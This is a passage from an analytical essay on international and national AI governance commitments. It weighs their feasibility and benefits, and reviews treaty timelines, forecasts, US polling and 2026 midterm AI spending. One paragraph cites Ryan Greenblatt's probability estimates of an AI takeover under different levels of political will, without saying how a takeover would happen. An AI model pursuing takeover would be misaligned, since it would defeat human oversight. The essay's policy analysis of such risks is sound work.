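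The estimates are rough for other reasons too. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the pragmatic efforts only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law. A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. The largest risks also had the most room to fall, so a big drop may reflect a high starting point more than an effective remedy. Finally, the experts estimated what would happen if the efforts were made, so their estimates don't account for how likely that is.

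### Why the easiest promises tend to do least

The most beneficial commitments are often the least feasible, mainly because a commitment reduces danger by making powerful governments and companies act differently. The more it changes what they do, the more they have to give up and the harder they resist. A promise to exchange views about risk requires almost nothing of anyone, so both Washington and Beijing can accept it by the end of a summit. Agreeing to stop training larger models, by contrast, would make the leading companies give up their main product.

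The order also partly reflects which measures are missing from the list. Governments tend to adopt easy, very useful measures without a long campaign, and nobody bothers to propose difficult, useless ones. That leaves advocates to argue mostly about easy measures with small benefits and difficult measures with large ones. Ease and benefit would therefore seem to conflict among the policies still under discussion, even if they were unrelated among all possible policies.

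In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares several levels of political will. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent with strong international cooperation, which gives the world about ten years to work on safety, and at 75 per cent with almost no effort by anyone. Between these he describes a US government that secures one to three years for safety work, a leading company that spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, and a small team with limited computing power inside a company.

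International cooperation is by far the best of these outcomes, but Greenblatt advises people to concentrate on the company that uses its lead and the small internal team. Neither requires a government commitment, so on his view work inside AI companies is a strong alternative to campaigning for commitments. His figures are one person's judgment, and the gap between 75 per cent and 7 is so large that a reader who thought an international agreement even slightly more achievable than he does could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

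Feasibility also differs from d, the amount by which a campaign raises the probability of adoption. Suppose a campaign multiplies the odds of adoption by one and a half. A channel that is 50 per cent likely without the campaign becomes 60 per cent likely, a rise of ten percentage points. A halt treaty that is 1 per cent likely becomes about 1.5 per cent likely, a rise of half a point. These are the two values of d in the worked example. A promise that is already 95 per cent likely also gains little, less than two points. Campaigns add most to measures whose outcome is uncertain, and those vary by country and year.

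Ease and benefit do not always conflict. Some useful measures are missing because officials lack staff or information, and nobody powerful objects to them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which examines laws and policies in countries such as France, Germany and Brazil, suggests that working out what they can verify may be more urgent for these countries than deciding what to prohibit. It finds that the shortest route to binding rules is to attach consequences to evaluations of AI systems. For example, a government that already tests models could refuse to buy any that fail, which would require no new inspectors and no agreement with a rival.

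### The candidates compared

The table compares all the candidates in words rather than numbers, because the evidence rarely supports more than "large" or "small". Harm if broken includes harm to countries that trusted the promise and kept their own side. The ratings for ease of checking are based on the evidence on verification. The table leaves out d, which depends on the campaign as much as on the commitment.

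Some comparisons don't depend on how the columns are weighted. A limit on new data centres does at least as well in every column as a cap on training runs alone, since it is easier to check and leaves fewer spare chips for a sudden jump if it fails. Reporting laws do better than the wider promise on military force in every column except benefit. Most other pairs involve a trade-off, especially a halt versus the smaller steps. That choice depends on how likely the reader thinks a disaster is and how far rivals can be trusted.

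| Commitment | Benefit if kept | Harm if broken | Ease of checking | Value of partial adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Moderate | Small, since a country that keeps it is still safer from its own accidents | Very hard | Good: each country that keeps it helps |
| Human control of all major military operations | Moderate to large | Moderate, since a force that waits for people may lose to one that doesn't | Very hard | Mixed |
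| Incident channel | Moderate | Small, unless a rival treats silence as proof of an attack | Fairly easy to see whether anyone answers, hard to see what goes unreported | Small for one country alone, though its domestic reporting still helps |
| National reporting and audit laws | Modest | Small | Fairly easy for public models, hard for internal ones | Good |
| Mandatory tests before release | Moderate, and larger as tests improve | Small to moderate, mainly from false reassurance | Medium for public models, hard for internal ones | Mostly good if tests are short |
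| Conditional treaty with inspections | Large if the tests catch the danger in time | Moderate to large, since a rival may carry on during a pause | Medium | Some, because inspectors learn even if no pause follows |
| Limit on new data centres | Large | Moderate, since rivals can respond by building | Fairly easy for large sites, hard for small ones | Poor without both the United States and China |
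| Cap on training runs alone | Large at first, less as chips and ideas accumulate | Large, because a cheat can use the stored chips at once | Medium | Poor, and possibly harmful |
| Worldwide halt, including research | Very large if the danger is high, otherwise a heavy loss | Large, including the risk of war over enforcement | Medium for training, hard for research | Harmful if careful countries stop alone, better if the halt waits for named rivals |
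| Red lines on what AI systems can do | Anything from small to very large, depending on the wording | Moderate | Hard unless the text names a test | Fairly good as a shared norm |
| Export controls on chips | Disputed | Small to moderate | Medium, with smuggling and rented chips as the main gaps | Moderate, but leaks grow with each supplier outside |
| Promises of access and benefits | Moderate to large for poorer countries | Moderate for countries that relied on them | Easy if the promise names amounts and dates | Good, except for dangerous models that anyone can download |
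| Promises not to use future AI to dominate others | Very large | Very large if rivals lowered their guard | Impossible until the moment comes, apart from assets held abroad | Good while rivals keep their own defences |

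## Which commitments advocacy can change

Anyone deciding where to spend time or money on these commitments has to work out which governments are open to persuasion now and which would listen only after something frightened them.

### A moment of alarm

Oliver Guest studied this problem for Rethink Priorities in 2023, using the example of an agreement between the United States and China to regulate large training runs. He argued that no campaign could secure one before a "risk awareness moment", when key people become so worried about extreme dangers from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not certain. Senior officials, and probably the public, would have to reach that point in at least one of the two countries. That country's government could then offer the other an incentive to sign.

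If both countries had reached that point and advocates pushed hard, Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 per cent. He multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would first agree informally on what they wanted by a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow. Both figures are judgements rather than estimates from past cases, because he could find no good data on how often countries conclude proposed agreements.

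He did have past cases for the time it would take to reach a signature:

| Kind of past agreement | Weight Guest gave it | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years |
| The first agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
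| Those that a great power proposed and that concerned security | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years, or about 3.3 without the inspection agreements. Guest lowered the 4.5-year figure to four, with a range of two to eight, because frightened leaders would hurry. But all five groups leave out talks that failed, such as the six years of work on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The four-year estimate is therefore a guide to how long a successful negotiation takes, and is little help in judging how likely success is.

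Guest advised preparing before campaigning for an agreement. About 100 people then worked on AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and he wanted around eight of them to study strategy, draft proposals and watch for opportunities. An actual campaign might take 20 to 30 people, and he would have started one only if an exceptional opportunity arose, such as world leaders showing serious interest. He was most enthusiastic about ways to monitor computing power, which any such agreement would need.

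He mostly didn't try to assess how much good or harm the agreement would do. Someone who thinks a cap on training would backfire can accept all his figures and still oppose the agreement.

Several of Guest's premises look weaker after 2026. He thought that neither the public nor senior officials had yet come to take the dangers of AI seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so the American public may now be close to that point, though their president isn't. Guest was also waiting for world leaders to show interest. Some now have, in the Finnish and Norwegian call and in the talks between Trump and Xi, which strengthens the case for advocacy. But neither the American nor the Chinese government's public account of those talks mentions limits on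 training.

Guest's four-year timetable has become more worrying. If the alarm came today, the four years would end in December 2030. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives that year unless countries delay it. Guest never estimated how much time would pass between the alarm and a possible catastrophe.

### The odds of adoption

Forecasters doubt that the United States and China will soon join an AI treaty. In October 2025, participants in *Forecasting AI Futures*, a set of questions on the public prediction site Metaculus, gave a 16 per cent chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and a 25 per cent chance by 2035. They thought it more likely that both would sign one, giving a 26 per cent chance by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2035. The gap is reasonable, since American presidents sometimes sign treaties that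 the Senate never approves.

These forecasts had been falling. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35 per cent chance that such a treaty would be signed by 2030 and a 59 per cent chance by 2035. Fewer than 30 people answered each time, all before the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, so the figures may be too low now.

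National action looks much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 didn't count, because the models were already public. Experts who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers over general-purpose models, while those who expected a later one thought companies would hold back dangerous models voluntarily, leaving governments nothing to restrict.

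A campaign could help a lot when a government is as likely as not to block a release in an emergency, but blocking one release doesn't commit the government to blocking the next. Advocates could make a more lasting difference by persuading a government to state publicly, in advance, which test results would lead it to block a model.

### What voters say they want

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support for a halt is much less stable. In the same month, Politico asked about a pause, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The clearest evidence on wording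 is in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. The survey compared the same options with different alternatives.

| Poll, 2026 | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Which of four paces should US companies adopt? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Politico, September | Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
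| Data for Progress, September | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |

Support for stopping runs from 21 to 68 per cent, depending mostly on the alternative offered. Campaigners and industry lobbyists both mislead people when they quote only the figure that suits them. Voters seem to dislike having no rules much more than they like a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

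A proposal to regulate AI will probably lose some support once opponents bring up China, though not necessarily its majority. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of respondents wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, but the question didn't mention a rival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

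Fewer pollsters ask about international commitments. The AI Policy Institute found 55 per cent in favour of coordinating standards with allies and 26 per cent against. In 2024, 77 per cent favoured an international agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that could inspect large-scale AI, according to The Fulcrum. Respondents in these polls did not have to consider Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which a treaty would involve.

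### From polls to policy

Public support can have very little effect on what a government does. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that in the summer of 2025, 74 per cent of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to enforce it. That October, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021) gave a 5 per cent chance that the country would sign such a ban before 2031.

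Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar mismatch between policy and public preferences in a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals whose features varied at random and chose the one they preferred. They chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. American policy, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, was the furthest from these preferences, including those of Americans. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety than others did, which matters because officials and legislators mostly come from that group.

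Some evidence points the other way. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article by political scientists in the Cobb County Courier, notes that lawmakers who left states free to regulate were in line with majority opinion, but leaves open whether opinion was their reason. Senators may have wanted to protect their own states' powers.

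Legislators respond more to opinions that decide votes, and it's unclear whether opinions about AI do. Exit polls in November 2026 found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported just before the election that voters didn't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, and that anger about data centres had more to do with electricity bills than with abstract fears. The exit-poll question combined AI and data centres, so a voter worried only about her electricity bill could have called them a major factor.

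Limits on new data centres give advocates an unusual opening, because they are popular and also among the stronger candidates for an international agreement. About 60 per cent of voters support them, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But when a town refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it in another town or abroad. Local refusals wouldn't do much about superintelligence unless they led to a national limit, and then to a matching one in China.

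### Money and legislators

Companies and investors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors, who include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which supports stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta has its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

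NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of the 17 Public First backed. That comparison barely measures influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The primary race of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, is more informative. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led on AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

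The spending may most affect legislators it never targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, told Wired that Leading the Future was trying to intimidate lawmakers out of working on AI safety. Election results don't show when a legislator quietly drops a bill. Still, the threat weakened during the year. According to an analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, the two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections, once they saw how voters felt. After the results, some Democrats claimed a mandate to regulate the industry (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

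The industry's best-known demand, that states be barred from regulating AI, is also unpopular. Only 16 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey support it. But half would let states act only until Congress passes a law, so a federal law that overrides the states could still be popular if it imposed real duties. A new Congress is about to decide whether states may set stricter rules than the federal ones, so a month spent on the text of that law looks well timed, although Trump could veto it.

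An extra dollar would probably do more outside election campaigns. In a primary where two groups have already spent $23 million, one more advertisement changes very little. If Guest's eight researchers cost $200,000 each a year (an invented figure), the $15 million that Public First spent on Bores would have paid for more than nine years of their work.

### What middle powers can do alone

Countries such as Britain, Canada and Brazil can't cap frontier training by agreeing among themselves, since most of it happens elsewhere. Guest also doubted that they could press the United States and China into a treaty. He reasoned that the two countries would make one themselves if they wanted it, and that stigma influences great powers less than campaigners against nuclear weapons tend to believe.

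In 1997, Canada and other middle powers concluded a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, even though the United States, Russia and China didn't join. Its members have since destroyed tens of millions of mines. Each country that gave up its mines made its own fields safer, whatever the great powers did. But Finland, which now leads the call for control of frontier AI, left the treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia. A middle-power agreement on AI would last longest if its commitments were worth keeping even when members' rivals didn't join.

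Several useful steps pass that test:

- The EU could publish the standard it will apply when it decides whether to order a dangerous model off its market.
- The Council of Europe's convention is still four ratifications short, so a campaign in one small parliament could supply a quarter of what is missing, though the benefit would be modest.
- Two friendly governments could let each other's inspectors into a data centre and publish what went wrong. Washington and Beijing could then start from a tested method.
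- American allies could settle what they would want from an agreement with China. Guest thought the most achievable route was probably for the United States and its allies to reach an informal understanding first, because China wouldn't accept limits that left out American allies able to build advanced AI.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, so leaders in those countries have public support for working through international bodies. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Advocates therefore have an easier audience in Berlin or Brasília than in Washington, though Germany and Brazil are less powerful than the United States.

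### The ideal or the attainable

Advocates disagree about whether to ask for what they think is necessary or for what they might get. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of both houses of Congress have asked MIRI for concrete proposals. MIRI mostly offers proposals that are harder to pass but that it thinks would deal with the central danger, rather than easier bills that lead to stronger ones. Its draft treaty is meant for a world whose leaders have already recognised that danger. Supporters of this approach reason that politicians can't choose a solution nobody has described to them, and that other people can negotiate the compromises. The AI Futures Project asks for something in between. According to Axios, it thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down.

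A bold demand may also help modest ones by making them look moderate. The order of events in 2026 fits this. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban in September, Trahan proposed stricter federal rules in November, and in December the Trump administration was setting dates for outside audits. But a series of AI-enabled break-ins and a Democratic victory came in the same months, and either could explain the change as well as the proposed ban does.

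The opposite fear is that extreme demands discredit everyone associated with them. Guest had heard that *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film about swarms of tiny killer drones, hurt its makers' credibility with American officials who found it sensationalist. This is hearsay about one film, and the officials may have objected to its tone more than to the ban it called for.

The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that most support for a ban shifts to a modest option when people are offered both. This is good news for people who want mandatory standards, since a loud campaign for a ban might end with legislators choosing standards, but it is worrying for those who believe that only a halt will prevent extinction. The survey can't show whether hearing about a ban increases support for standards, but a pollster could easily test this by describing the ban to half the respondents before asking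 everyone about standards.

David Manheim, who closely followed the pandemic treaty negotiations, argues that countries usually agree on a treaty's goal first and settle the details as they negotiate. He is replying to sceptics who refuse to discuss a treaty until they have seen its text. When the pandemic talks began in 2021, governments agreed that they needed a treaty but not on what it should do, and he thinks the result contains no real commitments. Nuclear negotiators had a clear goal, preventing nuclear war, and worked towards it through many treaties that each dealt with part of the problem. Manheim thinks the goal for AI is just as clear: nobody should build superintelligence until people are sure it is safe. Negotiators could then decide which chips to track and where to set the limits, and revise both later.

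A reader pointed out that MIRI had already written a draft treaty. Manheim answered that such drafts wouldn't determine the terms of a real treaty, because complete solutions written before the parties negotiate are rarely effective. His example was the American plan of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which the Soviet Union countered with its own plan.

Manheim is right that lacking a draft agreement is no reason to refuse to talk. But governments share his goal less than he suggests. Trump, for example, wants the United States to win the AI race. Agreements can also take a long time to reach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and Manheim admits the world was lucky that nuclear weapons were built slowly. Even the pandemic agreement, in which governments gave up very little, took about four years. If AI leaves less time than that, drafts are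 worth writing now, so that officials have them when they are willing to negotiate. The most useful drafts would address the issues most likely to stall talks, such as who counts the chips and who decides when a limit can rise.
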